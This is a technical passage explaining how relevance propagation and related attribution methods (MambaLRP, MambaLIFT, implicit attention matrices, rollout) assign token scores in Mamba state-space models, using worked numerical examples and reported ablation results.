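These figures assume storing every channel's matrix. Mamba-Attribution needs only the average of these matrices, which can be computed by adding one channel at a time. A single matrix for 3,137 tokens takes about 40 MB, so memory isn't a fundamental obstacle. Ali and colleagues note that this approach makes poor use of graphics cards, which are fast because they process many channels at once. The computation time would still grow with the square of the sequence length.

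Raw attention and rollout can avoid the quadratic cost altogether. Raw attention needs only one row per layer, and the running product from earlier computes a row in time proportional to the length of the sequence. Ali and colleagues give the same estimate for their methods in general, but rollout needs more than one row. In the worked example, the route from token 1 through position 2 depends on the second row of the first layer's matrix. Fortunately, rollout only requires multiplying a row of scores r by each matrix, and a recurrence that runs backwards through the sequence can do this without constructing the matrix:

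$$s_i = r_i C_i + s_{i+1} A_{i+1}, \qquad (r\alpha)_j = s_j B_j,$$

starting with $s_{L+1} = 0$. Averaging the result over channels and adding r for the skip connection gives the scores for the layer below. Mamba-Attribution can't use this shortcut because it has to know the sign of each entry before it can clip the negative ones.

LaTIM needs the most storage for a complete map, since it produces a whole vector for every pair of tokens. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens and vectors of length 1,024, that is about 4 GB per layer at 32-bit precision, or half as much without the pairs that causality rules out. Explaining a single output in one layer takes only one vector per input token, about 4 MB.

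## How is relevance propagated backwards through a Mamba block?

Layer-wise relevance propagation gets token scores from a single backward pass, without building any matrices. If unit k has relevance $R_k$ and adds up inputs $a_i$ with weights $w_{ik}$, the basic rule of Bach and colleagues sends input i the share

$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k.$$

A unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the units it feeds into. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with relevance 4. The contributions add up to 2, so the inputs get 3/2 and −1/2 of the relevance, which is 6 and −2. When contributions almost cancel, their sum is close to zero and dividing by it makes the shares very large, so many implementations add a small constant to the sum.

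The basic rule covers weighted sums, but recurrent networks also multiply input-dependent numbers by one another. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended LRP to the LSTM, an older recurrent network whose gates multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1. They gave all of the product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate, because the gate has already determined in the forward pass how much of the signal gets through. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, similarly held the weights in attention constant, so that relevance passes only to the values. They also showed that such rules need no special code, because Gradient × Input gives the same scores when the right terms are held constant. MambaLRP applies the same strategy to Mamba.

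### Gradient × Input as a propagation rule

For a layer with inputs x and outputs y, the chain rule turns Gradient × Input into a rule for passing relevance backwards:

$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_k \frac{R(y_k)}{y_k}\,\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a weighted sum without a bias, this is the same as the basic rule. One can therefore check each operation in a network to see whether the total relevance is the same at its input and output.

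In many cases, we can test whether Gradient × Input conserves relevance through an operation by multiplying all its inputs by a constant c. If this multiplies the output by c, relevance is conserved. If it multiplies the output by c², the relevance doubles, and if the output stays the same, the input scores add up to zero. These results follow from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Mamba contains operations of all three kinds, and some whose outputs don't scale by any fixed power of c. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues identified three parts of the Mamba block where conservation fails: the SiLU activation, the selective scan and the gate.

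### The SiLU activation

The SiLU computes $y = x\,\sigma(x)$. If S is the output score, Gradient × Input gives

$$R(x) = R(y) + \frac{\partial S}{\partial y}\,\sigma'(x)\,x^2 = \big[1 + x\,(1-\sigma(x))\big]\,R(y).$$

At x = 2 the factor in brackets is 1.24, so the relevance grows by about a quarter. At x = −2 the factor is −0.76, so the relevance changes sign and evidence for a class is counted as evidence against it.

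The extra term comes from the derivative of the sigmoid. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues remove it by holding the sigmoid constant:

$$y = x\,[\sigma(x)]_{\text{const}}, \qquad R(x) = R(y).$$

The brackets mark a quantity that keeps its value in the forward pass but has a derivative of zero in the backward pass. Wolf and colleagues likewise treated the sigmoids as fixed coefficients in the full-block matrix. The rule is easy to overlook. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early LRP code for transformers had rules for the attention layers but none for the activations in the feed-forward layers.

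### The selective scan

The scan multiplies the input by coefficients that depend on the input. For a single token in a model with one channel and a step size fixed at 1, if $b_1$ and $C_1$ both equal $x_1$, the output is $x_1^3$ and Gradient × Input assigns the token three times that output. In a real block, this ratio is not fixed, because the step size goes through a softplus and an exponential, and the coefficients depend on every channel.

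Rezaei Jafari and colleagues derive the imbalance for one step of the recurrence:

$$R(x_t) + R(h_{t-1}) = R(h_t) + R(y_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the relevance that flows through the coefficients. They remove this term by holding all the selection coefficients constant:

$$h_t = [A_t]_{\text{const}}\,h_{t-1} + [B_t]_{\text{const}}\,x_t, \qquad y_t = [C_t]_{\text{const}}\,h_t.$$

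What remains is a series of weighted sums, so the basic rule applies. For coordinate m of the state, the explicit rules are

$$
\begin{aligned}
R(x_t) &= \sum_m \frac{B_t[m]\,x_t}{h_t[m]}\,R(h_t[m]),\\
R(h_{t-1}[m]) &= \frac{A_t[m]\,h_{t-1}[m]}{h_t[m]}\,R(h_t[m]) + \frac{C_{t-1}[m]\,h_{t-1}[m]}{y_{t-1}}\,R(y_{t-1}).
\end{aligned}
$$

In the three-token example, the inputs are 2, −1 and 1, the states are 2, 0.5 and 0.65, and the third output is 1.3. If that output is the score to explain, its relevance of 1.3 goes back to the last state. Token 3 contributed 0.25 of that state's 0.65 and the previous state contributed 0.4, so token 3 gets a relevance of 0.5 and the previous state gets 0.8. The previous state's value of 0.5 is the sum of +1 from the first state and −0.5 from token 2. Token 2 therefore gets −0.8, and 1.6 goes through the first state to token 1. These are the same contributions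 that the scan-only matrix gave.

### The link to the implicit attention matrix

This agreement holds for any input. With the coefficients held constant, the derivative of $y_i$ with respect to $x_j$ is $\alpha_{ij}$, so Gradient × Input gives

$$R(x_j) = \sum_{i\ge j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial y_i}\,\alpha_{ij}\,x_j.$$

The relevance of a scan input is the sum of its contributions to the outputs, each weighted by how strongly the score depends on that output. For example, suppose that $C_2 = 1$, so the second row of the matrix is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and that the score is half of the second output plus the third output. Token 1 then gets 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 2.1, token 2 gets −1.05 and token 3 gets 0.5. The total is 1.55, which equals the score, 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.3.

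LRP and the matrix methods therefore use the same linearised scan, and both miss whatever a token contributes by changing the coefficients. Raw attention, rollout and Mamba-Attribution average the matrices over channels and never multiply by the inputs, while LRP multiplies each channel's derivative by that channel's input before summing. In an earlier example, two channels had gradients of 1 and −1 and weights of 0.6 and −0.6, and Mamba-Attribution gave the token a score of zero. If the token's input is 1 in both channels, LRP gives it 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

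LRP can get these scores without computing α. It uses the same backward recurrence that makes rollout efficient, but with the derivatives $\partial S/\partial y_i$ in place of the rollout scores and a final multiplication by each input. Once the coefficients are constant, ordinary backpropagation performs this calculation automatically, and the computation required grows in proportion to the sequence length.

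Before Mamba, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues derived a similar formula for LSTMs in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019). They propagated relevance back through an LSTM's memory and found that each earlier input's share includes the product of all the later forget gates, which have the same role as the decays $A_t$. But the derivation assumes that the values written to memory depend only on the current input. In a real LSTM they also depend on the previous output, so the network has no exact equivalent of α.

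### The gate

After the first two repairs, the scan's output $z_A$ and the gate $z_B$ are both linear in the block's input, apart from biases. Their product grows with the square of that input, so Gradient × Input doubles the relevance. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correct this by holding half of the product constant:

$$y = \tfrac12\,z_A z_B + \tfrac12\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{const}}, \qquad R(z_A) = R(z_B) = \tfrac12 R(y).$$

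Holding $z_B$ constant instead would send all the relevance to the scan. Arras and colleagues took this approach in LSTMs, and the full-block matrix uses it too.

To compare the two, suppose a gate of 0.6 multiplies the third output in the three-token example, giving 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78. (The earlier convolution example happened to have the same total, but its gate and scan inputs were different.) Any relevance assigned to the gate again ends up at token 3.

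| Treatment of the gate | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | +0.96 | −0.48 | +1.08 | 1.56 |
| Gate held constant | +0.96 | −0.48 | +0.30 | 0.78 |
| Relevance halved | +0.48 | −0.24 | +0.54 | 0.78 |

Halving the relevance sends 0.39 to the scan, which passes 0.48, −0.24 and 0.15 to tokens 1, 2 and 3. The other 0.39 goes through the gate to token 3, raising its score to 0.54. Token 3 then has the highest score, whereas token 1 does if the gate is treated as constant. Both versions conserve relevance exactly, so we can't use conservation to decide which token mattered most.

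Halving also gives exactly half of the Gradient × Input scores, so it doesn't change the order of tokens within this block. It makes a difference because skip connections pass relevance on without doubling it. Without halving, the weight of a route through ten gates, relative to a route that bypasses them all, would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues argue that halving better preserves the direction of the gradient. This is true in that halving shrinks the gradient at the product without changing its direction, whereas holding one factor constant removes part of the gradient. They didn't test holding the scan's output constant, because this would cut off the branch that carries information over long distances.

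### Normalisation and convolution

The normalisation layers cause an even worse problem for Gradient × Input. Mamba's normalisation, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Doubling the vector therefore leaves the output almost unchanged, so the input scores add up to almost zero. For example, the vector (3, 4) is divided by 3.54. If the output score is the first normalised entry, 0.85, Gradient × Input gives the two entries scores of 0.54 and −0.54.

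Ali, Schnake and colleagues analysed the same problem in LayerNorm, the version used in many transformers, which also subtracts the mean. The fraction of relevance that survives is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]},$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the relevance remains. They hold the divisor constant, and MambaLRP adopts this rule. Since RMSNorm doesn't subtract a mean, each entry simply keeps its relevance. In the example, the first entry gets 0.85 and the second gets nothing.

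In the earlier example for READ, a block doubled the vector just before the final normalisation, which left the output unchanged. Because this rule holds the divisor constant, LRP still credits that block with half of the score. This is defensible as an account of where the final vector came from, but misleading as a prediction of what would happen without the block.

Convolutions are weighted sums, so the basic rule works for them, and MambaLRP uses it in language models. For Vision Mamba, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use a variant, the generalised γ-rule, to reduce noise. If $c_{ij}$ is what input j contributes to output i, the γ-rule multiplies the contributions that have the same sign as the output by 1 + γ, with γ = 0.25, then divides the relevance in proportion to the resulting values. For contributions of 3 and −2 to an output with relevance 1, the basic rule gives scores of 3 and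 −2. The γ-rule increases the 3 to 3.75 and gives 3.75/1.75 = 2.14 and −2/1.75 = −1.14. The scores still sum to 1, but both are smaller in magnitude.

The γ-rule can also erase information. In the earlier convolution example, tokens 1 and 2 contributed +1 and −1 to one position. The basic rule, in its gradient form, keeps these as two opposite scores, as the full-block matrix does. The γ-rule gives both tokens a score of zero, because the output is zero and has no relevance to divide between them.

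Using the γ-rule in the convolutions makes little difference in practice. On ImageNet, the perturbation gap was 4.715 with this variant and 4.684 with the basic rule everywhere. Using the γ-rule in all the convolutions and linear layers reduced the gap to 4.196. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose the best of eight combinations using the same kind of test they used to evaluate the method, but its advantage of 0.031 over the basic rule hardly affects their results.

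### Running the modified backward pass

In the deep learning library PyTorch, `detach()` returns its input unchanged but stops gradients from passing through it. MambaLRP detaches the terms in brackets and then runs Gradient × Input on the modified model, which makes the same predictions as the original.

| Operation | Total relevance under Gradient × Input | Modified operation | Explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
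| SiLU | Changes by a factor of $1 + x(1-\sigma(x))$ | $x\,[\sigma(x)]$ | $R(x) = R(y)$ |
| Selective scan | Changes through the coefficients | $[A_t]h_{t-1} + [B_t]x_t$ and $[C_t]h_t$ | In proportion to contributions |
| Gate | Doubles | $\tfrac12 z_A z_B + \tfrac12[z_A z_B]$ | Half to each factor |
| RMSNorm | Almost vanishes | $x\,/\,[\text{root mean square}]$ | $R(x) = R(y)$ |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked conservation by comparing the output score with the sum of the input scores, for a language model on film reviews and for Vision Mamba on ImageNet. The two differed widely under Gradient × Input and were close under MambaLRP. The remaining gap comes from biases in the linear layers and convolutions. An implementation can divide a bias equally among the inputs, as Bach and colleagues did in one of their examples. This makes the totals match but doesn't explain anything more.

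The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass. On a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and a single A100 graphics card, the average times for explaining one short biography were:

| Method | Standard code (s) | Optimised scan (s) |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.43 | 0.031 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.76 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients, 30 steps | 22.81 | 0.974 |

MambaLRP is about 50 times faster than Integrated Gradients with standard code and about 30 times faster with the optimised scan, mostly because Integrated Gradients takes 30 steps. MambaLRP is also slightly faster than Gradient × Input, probably because its backward pass can skip the detached terms. The times with the optimised scan are the more useful guide, as they were on VideoMamba.

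These modifications have to be written into the code of each architecture. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, try to avoid this by attaching rules to basic operations such as addition and multiplication instead of to whole layers. Their software, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations, which cover 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including a Mamba model. However, coverage means only that relevance can pass through an operation, and the faithfulness tests they highlight are on transformers and an image network, not on Mamba.

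Another concern is that their rule for addition divides relevance in proportion to absolute values, so both terms of a sum get relevance of the same sign. In the three-token example, the second state is the sum of +1 and −0.5 and has a relevance of 0.8. The rule would give token 2 a score of +0.27 instead of −0.8, even though the token lowered the output.

### How much each rule contributes

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the rules by removing them one at a time and measuring the perturbation gap. They did this for the 130-million-parameter language model on SST-2 film reviews and for a small Vision Mamba on ImageNet.

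| Version | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate held constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Without the scan rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Removing the scan rule shrinks the gap by 71% on film reviews and by 97% on photographs. The gate rule has a moderate effect. The SiLU rule changes the gap by only about 2%, and it's unclear whether this is a real improvement because the table gives no margins of error.

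The loss from dropping the scan rule on ImageNet probably overstates the rule's importance. A plainer version of LRP in the same paper, with the normalisation rule but none of the three Mamba rules, had a gap of 2.548, so dropping the scan rule alone was much worse than doing without all three. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't discuss this discrepancy. Perhaps the rules interact badly when only some are present, or perhaps the plainer version handles the scan differently in code. Either way, adding up the losses in the table won't show what each rule contributes.

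The results for the gate also cast some doubt on conservation as the reason for MambaLRP's success. Leaving the gate unrepaired doubles the relevance, yet this version did better on both datasets than holding the gate constant, which conserves relevance. The halving version also conserves relevance, and it had the largest gap. Both of the better versions pass some relevance through the gate to its input, which seems to matter more here than conserving the total.

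### Should a gate receive relevance?

However, Arras and colleagues found evidence against halving in 2019, when they compared several rules for products in an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes. They tested the rules by deleting up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences. Giving all the relevance to the signal was among the best methods for finding the words that mattered, while halving it was almost equivalent to deleting words at random.

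They also trained tiny LSTMs to add two numbers hidden in a longer sequence, so that the correct scores were known. When the signal received all the relevance, the correlation between scores and numbers was above 0.999. When it received half, the correlation was only 0.29 for the first number and 0.51 for the second, and almost half of the relevance went to irrelevant positions.

These results conflict less with MambaLRP than they seem to. An LSTM multiplies its memory by a forget gate at every step, so halving the relevance at that gate would leave less than a thousandth of it after ten steps. MambaLRP halves the relevance only once per block, after the scan. Inside the recurrence it assigns all the relevance to the signal, which is the rule that worked best for LSTMs. Mamba's SiLU gate can also be negative or much larger than one, so it can carry more information than an LSTM gate, which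 stays between 0 and 1. Nobody seems to have tested whether this explains the different results.

Even in an LSTM, a gate can carry information that an explanation should include. In another of Arras and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to pick up a money bag before any coins counted towards its reward. An LSTM without forget or output gates learned to predict the final reward, using its input gate to start counting coins once the agent had the bag. The money bag got a relevance score of zero when all the relevance went to the signal, but it got some relevance when the gate and signal each received half. The problem is similar in Mamba, where the gate's input can determine whether the scan's output counts at all.

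Halving has since become common outside Mamba. Many recent transformers have a gate in each feed-forward layer. *RelP* (2025), a method for finding the components responsible for a transformer's output, halves relevance at these gates in Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same rule.

### Products of more than two factors

Extending equal splitting from the gate to the selection coefficients would make the result depend on how the code groups the factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, halving gives the factors 2, 3 and 4 relevance of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Yet setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by the same amount, 24.

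The same problem appeared in a small linear attention model trained on handwritten digits. Linear attention produces the same output whether it multiplies queries by keys first or keys by values first, but the two orders gave different relevance scores. This matters for Mamba because the write to the state, $\Delta_t b_t x_t$, has three factors, and because Mamba-2 can run either as a recurrence or as masked attention. MambaLRP avoids the problem inside the scan by holding all the coefficients constant. Both ways of running Mamba-2 then give token j the same contribution, $\alpha_{ij}x_j$.

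You et al. also compared the two treatments of attention in BERT, an older transformer. Holding the attention weights constant agreed better with leave-one-out scores, although earlier work had found that splitting relevance between weights and values did better in tests that insert or delete many inputs. The advantage of constant weights came mainly from the middle and later layers. Which treatment is better may therefore depend on the test, and the ablation of Mamba's gate used only one test, perturbation gaps.

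Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, propose a split that doesn't depend on grouping. Their method compares the actual input with a reference input and explains the difference between the two output scores. For a product abc, let $a^0$, $b^0$ and $c^0$ be the values of the factors on the reference input, and let Δ stand for the change from the reference to the actual value. (It doesn't mean the step size here.) The first factor gets

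$$R_a = b^0c^0\,\Delta a + \tfrac12\,c^0\,\Delta a\,\Delta b + \tfrac12\,b^0\,\Delta a\,\Delta c + \tfrac13\,\Delta a\,\Delta b\,\Delta c,$$

and the other two follow the same pattern. Each factor gets full credit for the change it causes alone, half of what it causes jointly with one other factor, and a third of what needs all three.

If the reference values are all zero, the factors 2, 3 and 4 get 8 each, no matter how the network groups them. With two factors and a reference of zero, each factor gets half, which is MambaLRP's rule for the gate. Any other reference changes the shares. If the reference values are all one, for example, the factors get 5.5, 8 and 9.5, which add up to 24 − 1 = 23.

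Kakati and Puhan developed the method for VMamba, an image classifier that scans each picture along four routes, and averaged the scores over four reference images of random noise. Biases cancel in the difference between the run on the picture and the run on a reference, so the scores add up almost exactly to that difference. Their rules also pass relevance to the step size and to $b_t$, and from there back to the tokens that determined them.

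## What is lost when the selection coefficients are held constant?

The implicit attention matrix, MambaLRP, READ and Pitorro and Treviso's LaTIM all take the selection coefficients from the actual run and treat them as constants. They therefore credit a token for the input it adds to the state but not for its effect on the coefficients.

The three-token example shows how much holding the coefficients constant can leave out. The inputs are 2, −1 and 1, the third output is 1.3, and token 2 contributes −0.8 to it with constant coefficients. But suppose that the second decay, $A_2$, depends on token 2, and that setting $x_2$ to 0 would raise it from 0.5 to 0.9. The state would then be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 after the second step and 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.25 = 1.69 after the third, so the output would be 3.38. Token 2 therefore changed the output by −2.08, of which −0.8 came from its own input and −1.28 from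 erasing part of token 1. Fixed-coefficient methods leave the −1.28 out of token 2's score.

The score at least has the right sign here. But the step size depends on all the channels, so token 2 could have an input of 0 in this channel and still lower the decay from 0.9 to 0.5. Its score in this channel would then be 0, even though it erased almost half of what would have remained of token 1.

$A_t$ and $C_t$ contribute more to this problem than $B_t$. $B_t$ multiplies only the input at its own position, so token t gets the credit for its effect even when $B_t$ is held constant (apart from the convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens). $A_t$ and $C_t$ multiply a state that contains information from other tokens. $C_t$ matters most where a token determines which information the model retrieves. Liang and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions the playwright William Shakespeare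 and the composer William Walton. The names are the candidate answers, and the phrase "the author of the play" determines which one to use. If a recurrent layer used that phrase only to set a readout vector, a fixed-coefficient method would credit the name but not the phrase.

### Influence scores from control theory

Control theory seems to offer a way around the problem, since it studies how inputs steer the state of a system. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, used it to score the patches of an image. They first considered how strongly each patch can move the final state. The decays shrink the influence of early patches to almost nothing, and the resulting maps were bright mainly in the corners of the picture, where the scans start and end. They therefore switched to the outputs at all positions, which image classifiers of this kind usually average before making a prediction. In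 one channel, the new score is the sum of the absolute values in a column of the scan-only matrix:

$$s_j = \sum_{i \ge j} |\alpha_{ij}|.$$

The printed formula leaves out the decay at the receiving position because it numbers the steps of the recurrence differently. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are both 1, the three tokens in the example score 2.3, 1.3 and 0.5. These scores are unsigned, don't depend on the class, and don't include the values of the inputs. They also use the coefficients from the actual run. If $A_2$ were 0.9 instead of 0.5, token 1 would score 3.34, but token 2 would still score 1.3, so erasing token 1 makes no difference to token 2's score.

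A faster version uses the controllability Gramian, which measures how much of the state space the inputs can reach. With one state coordinate, it gives patch j a score of

$$\frac{C_j^2 B_j^2}{1-A_j^2}.$$

For the same $B_j$ and $C_j$, a patch with a decay of 0.5 gets about a quarter of the score of a patch with a decay of 0.9, so the formula gives lower scores to patches that erase more of the earlier input. It assumes constant coefficients, in which case $A_j$ describes how long the input of patch j lasts. In Mamba, $A_j$ determines how much of the earlier input is kept, and the decays of later patches determine how long the input of patch j lasts.

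Mabrok and Zafari argue that their approach is faithful by construction, but their evidence consists of heatmaps, and neither version of the approach addresses the objection. They applied only the first version, to mammograms, skin lesions and blood cells, and found that the maps became more concentrated in deeper layers. A follow-up, *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025), applied the same score to Mamba language models.

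### Why not use the full gradient?

The main defense of holding the coefficients constant is that the obvious alternative, letting the gradient flow through them, works badly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found plain gradient explanations noisy, and in their ablation MambaLRP did much worse without the rule that fixes the coefficients.

The formula for the decay suggests one reason. In a channel with A = −1,

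$$A_t = \exp(-\mathrm{softplus}(z)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}},$$

where z is the step-size projection, including its bias. This curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. A decay of 0.9 corresponds to z ≈ −2.20 and a decay of 0.5 to z = 0. If z changes linearly with $x_2$, Gradient × Input takes the slope at z = 0 and estimates the effect of erasing token 1 as −1.76 instead of −1.28. If $x_2$ were −3, the decay would be 0.012. Almost nothing of token 1 would remain, which would change the output by −2.84, but the curve is so flat there that Gradient × Input gives only −0.25. A token that erases nearly everything can therefore get less credit than one that erases half.

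So the ablation is good evidence against using local derivatives for the coefficients, but it doesn't show that the coefficients deserve no credit. Integrated Gradients gives them credit but needs many gradient evaluations. MambaLIFT (Kakati and Puhan) instead compares just two runs of the model and works with the changes between them.

### Dividing the difference between two runs

MambaLIFT follows an older method, DeepLIFT, in passing multipliers backwards through the network. A multiplier is the change in the logit attributed to each unit of change in a variable. At a function of one variable, such as the softplus or the exponential, MambaLIFT multiplies by the change in the output divided by the change in the input, where a gradient method would use the derivative. It therefore captures a large change in the output even if the curve is flat at the current input.

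Products need a rule for the part of the change that depends on both factors. With Δ again standing for the change from the reference run and a superscript 0 for a value in that run, the two-factor rule for a product ab is

$$R_a = b^0\,\Delta a + \tfrac12\,\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0\,\Delta b + \tfrac12\,\Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

In the example, let the reference differ only in having $x_2 = 0$. The transition at the second step is the product $A_2 h_1$. The decay $A_2$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while the earlier state $h_1$ is 2 in both runs, so the decay contributes 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8 to the second state and the change in $h_1$ contributes nothing. Each unit of the second state adds $C_3A_3 = 1.6$ to the output, so the decay contributes −1.28 to the output, which is the amount that was missing. The multipliers carry this contribution back through the exponential to the step size at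 position 2, and then to token 2.

The step size also affects the write, which multiplies it by $b_t$ and the input. The three-factor rule from the previous section applies to this product. With A = −1, the step size at position 2 rises from 0.105 to 0.693. If $b_2$ is the same in both runs, the −0.8 that enters through the write divides into −0.34 for the step size and −0.46 for the input. Token 2's full contribution is then:

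| Route | Contribution to $y_3$ | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Step size, through the decay | −1.28 | Selection |
| Step size, through the write | −0.34 | Selection |
| Input, through the write | −0.46 | Recurrent content |
| Total | −2.08 | |

Kakati and Puhan divide the relevance of every scan in this way, which is impossible with a method that holds the coefficients constant. Selection covers the step size, $b_t$ and $C_t$, and recurrent content covers the inputs that travel through the state. A third category, skip, covers the learned multiple of the current input that the scan adds to its output. The example has no such term. In VMamba-T, the smaller of their two models, recurrent content had positive relevance in all 14 blocks, while selection had negative relevance in nine.

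The same approach works for language models. DeltaTrace, by Liang and colleagues, uses ratios of changes, and in Gated DeltaNet layers it assigns credit to the gate that controls how much memory remains and the gate that controls how strongly the layer writes. Inside the recurrence, it goes through the factors of each product in two opposite orders and averages the results. This is equivalent to the two-factor rule when there are two factors, but it differs from the three-factor rule when there are three. If a key, a write gate and the correction being written are single numbers that rise from 0 to 2, 3 and 4, their product rises to 24. The key and the correction each get 12 and the write gate gets nothing, whereas MambaLIFT's rule would give 8 to each. The reference values in DeltaTrace are not normally zero, so the write gate usually gets some credit, but the amount still depends on the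 order of the factors.

### The reference changes the answer

Blanking only token 2 correctly measures the effect of token 2 alone, but an explanation that scores every token needs a reference in which every token is blank. Suppose that all three inputs are 0 in the reference and that only the coefficient $A_2$ changes. The earlier state now rises from 0 to 2 while the decay falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the two-factor rule divides their joint effect equally between them.

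| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant coefficients | +1.60 | −0.80 | +0.50 | +1.30 |
| Reference with token 2 blank | 0 | −2.08 | 0 | −2.08 |
| Reference with all tokens blank | +2.24 | −1.44 | +0.50 | +1.30 |

Token 2 now gets −0.64 instead of −1.28 for erasing token 1. The other half lowers the score of token 1, which would have been 2.88 with a decay of 0.9. The split is reasonable because the erasure needed both tokens, but −1.44 no longer predicts the effect of removing token 2.

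For photographs, the choice of reference makes a very large difference. Kakati and Puhan ranked pixels using several references and correlated each ranking with the one from a uniform image in the average colour of the training data. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

| Reference | Rank correlation with the average-colour reference |
|---|---|
| Black image | 0.11 |
| White image | 0.22 |
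| Heavily blurred picture | 0.30 |
| One image of random noise | 0.26 |
| Average over four noise images | 0.39 |

A black image and an image of average colour are both plausible baselines to represent a missing image. The average logit difference to be explained is almost the same for both (8.93 and 8.94), but the explanations have almost nothing in common. MambaLRP doesn't require the user to choose a baseline.

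The reference may also explain MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP in perturbation tests, which is small on held-out pictures. On the 1,000 pictures that Kakati and Puhan used to choose their settings, MambaLIFT with four noise references had a perturbation gap of 4.07 to 4.10 across the non-zero values of γ in the convolution rule. With the average-colour reference, the gap was 3.75 to 3.83, slightly below MambaLRP's 3.79 to 3.85. If the improvement came mainly from giving credit to the coefficients, one would expect some advantage with this reference too, especially as the test replaced pixels with the same colour. The two methods also treat normalisation differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coefficients. Testing MambaLIFT with constant coefficients and the same noise references would show how much that credit contributes, but Kakati and Puhan don't report such a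 test.

### Other divisions with the same total

Even with the reference fixed, a product can be divided exactly in several ways. Suppose all tokens are blank in the reference. One way is to multiply the change in the earlier state by the actual decay, 0.5, and assign the remainder to the decay. Token 1 then gets 1.6 and the decay gets nothing, which reproduces the scores with constant coefficients. Another is to multiply by the reference decay, 0.9. Token 1 then gets 2.88 and token 2 gets −2.08. The scores add up to 1.3 either way, as they do with MambaLIFT's equal division.

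Kakati and Puhan tried both alternatives on VMamba-T. Maps made with the actual decay had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the standard ones, but maps made with the reference decay had only 0.54. In another ablation, they kept the step size's route through the write and dropped its route through the decay, which carried the −1.28 in the example. The correlation with the full map was 0.935. This is perhaps the best available estimate of how much credit for forgetting matters, and it suggests a moderate effect on the ranking of pixels in photographs. The effect could well be larger in text, where a single word or a paragraph break might clear much of the state, but nobody seems to have measured it there.

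Applying the two-factor rule twice gave almost the same result as applying the three-factor rule directly, with correlations of 0.995 to 0.997 whichever two factors were multiplied first. Changing the factors one after another, so that the last to change gets the whole interaction, lowered the correlation to between 0.83 and 0.85. Ignoring the interactions altogether failed badly, as the scores then added up to about −1% of the logit difference.

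Long memory also matters. A map limited to what the scan read out within 16 steps of a contribution entering the state had a correlation of 0.93 with the full map. The correlation reached 0.998 only with a window of 256 steps.

### What the conservation audit measures

Kakati and Puhan compared the sum of the scores with the quantity each method tries to explain, and report the median relative error over the calibration pictures:

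| Method | Quantity explained | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | Logit | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| MambaLRP | Logit | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| MambaLIFT | Difference from the reference logits | 0.00000012 | 0.00000018 |

This result is less decisive for MambaLIFT than it looks, because the two methods have different targets. Consider a unit that computes 3x + 2, with x = 1. Its output is 5, and LRP assigns 3 to the input while the bias absorbs the other 2. With a reference of x = 0, the outputs are 5 and 2, and MambaLIFT assigns the whole difference of 3 to the input. Both methods give the input the same score, but LRP has an error of 2 because its target is the full output of 5, while MambaLIFT has no error because the bias is present in both runs and cancels.

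VMamba has many such constants, because its LayerNorm layers add a learned shift and its blocks contain feed-forward layers with biases. The Vision Mamba model that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used has neither, which helps explain why MambaLRP came closer to conservation on that model. An error of 0.31 on VMamba-T therefore doesn't mean that 31% of the explanation is wrong.

Exact conservation is still useful for finding programming errors. Kakati and Puhan checked the totals at 138 points inside VMamba-T and introduced four faults to see whether their tests would catch them. One fault, a wrong derivative for the SiLU where its input is the same in both runs, left the totals intact. They caught it only with a separate test, which checks that the multipliers approach the ordinary gradient as the reference approaches the picture.

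### Do the shares predict what happens without a mechanism?

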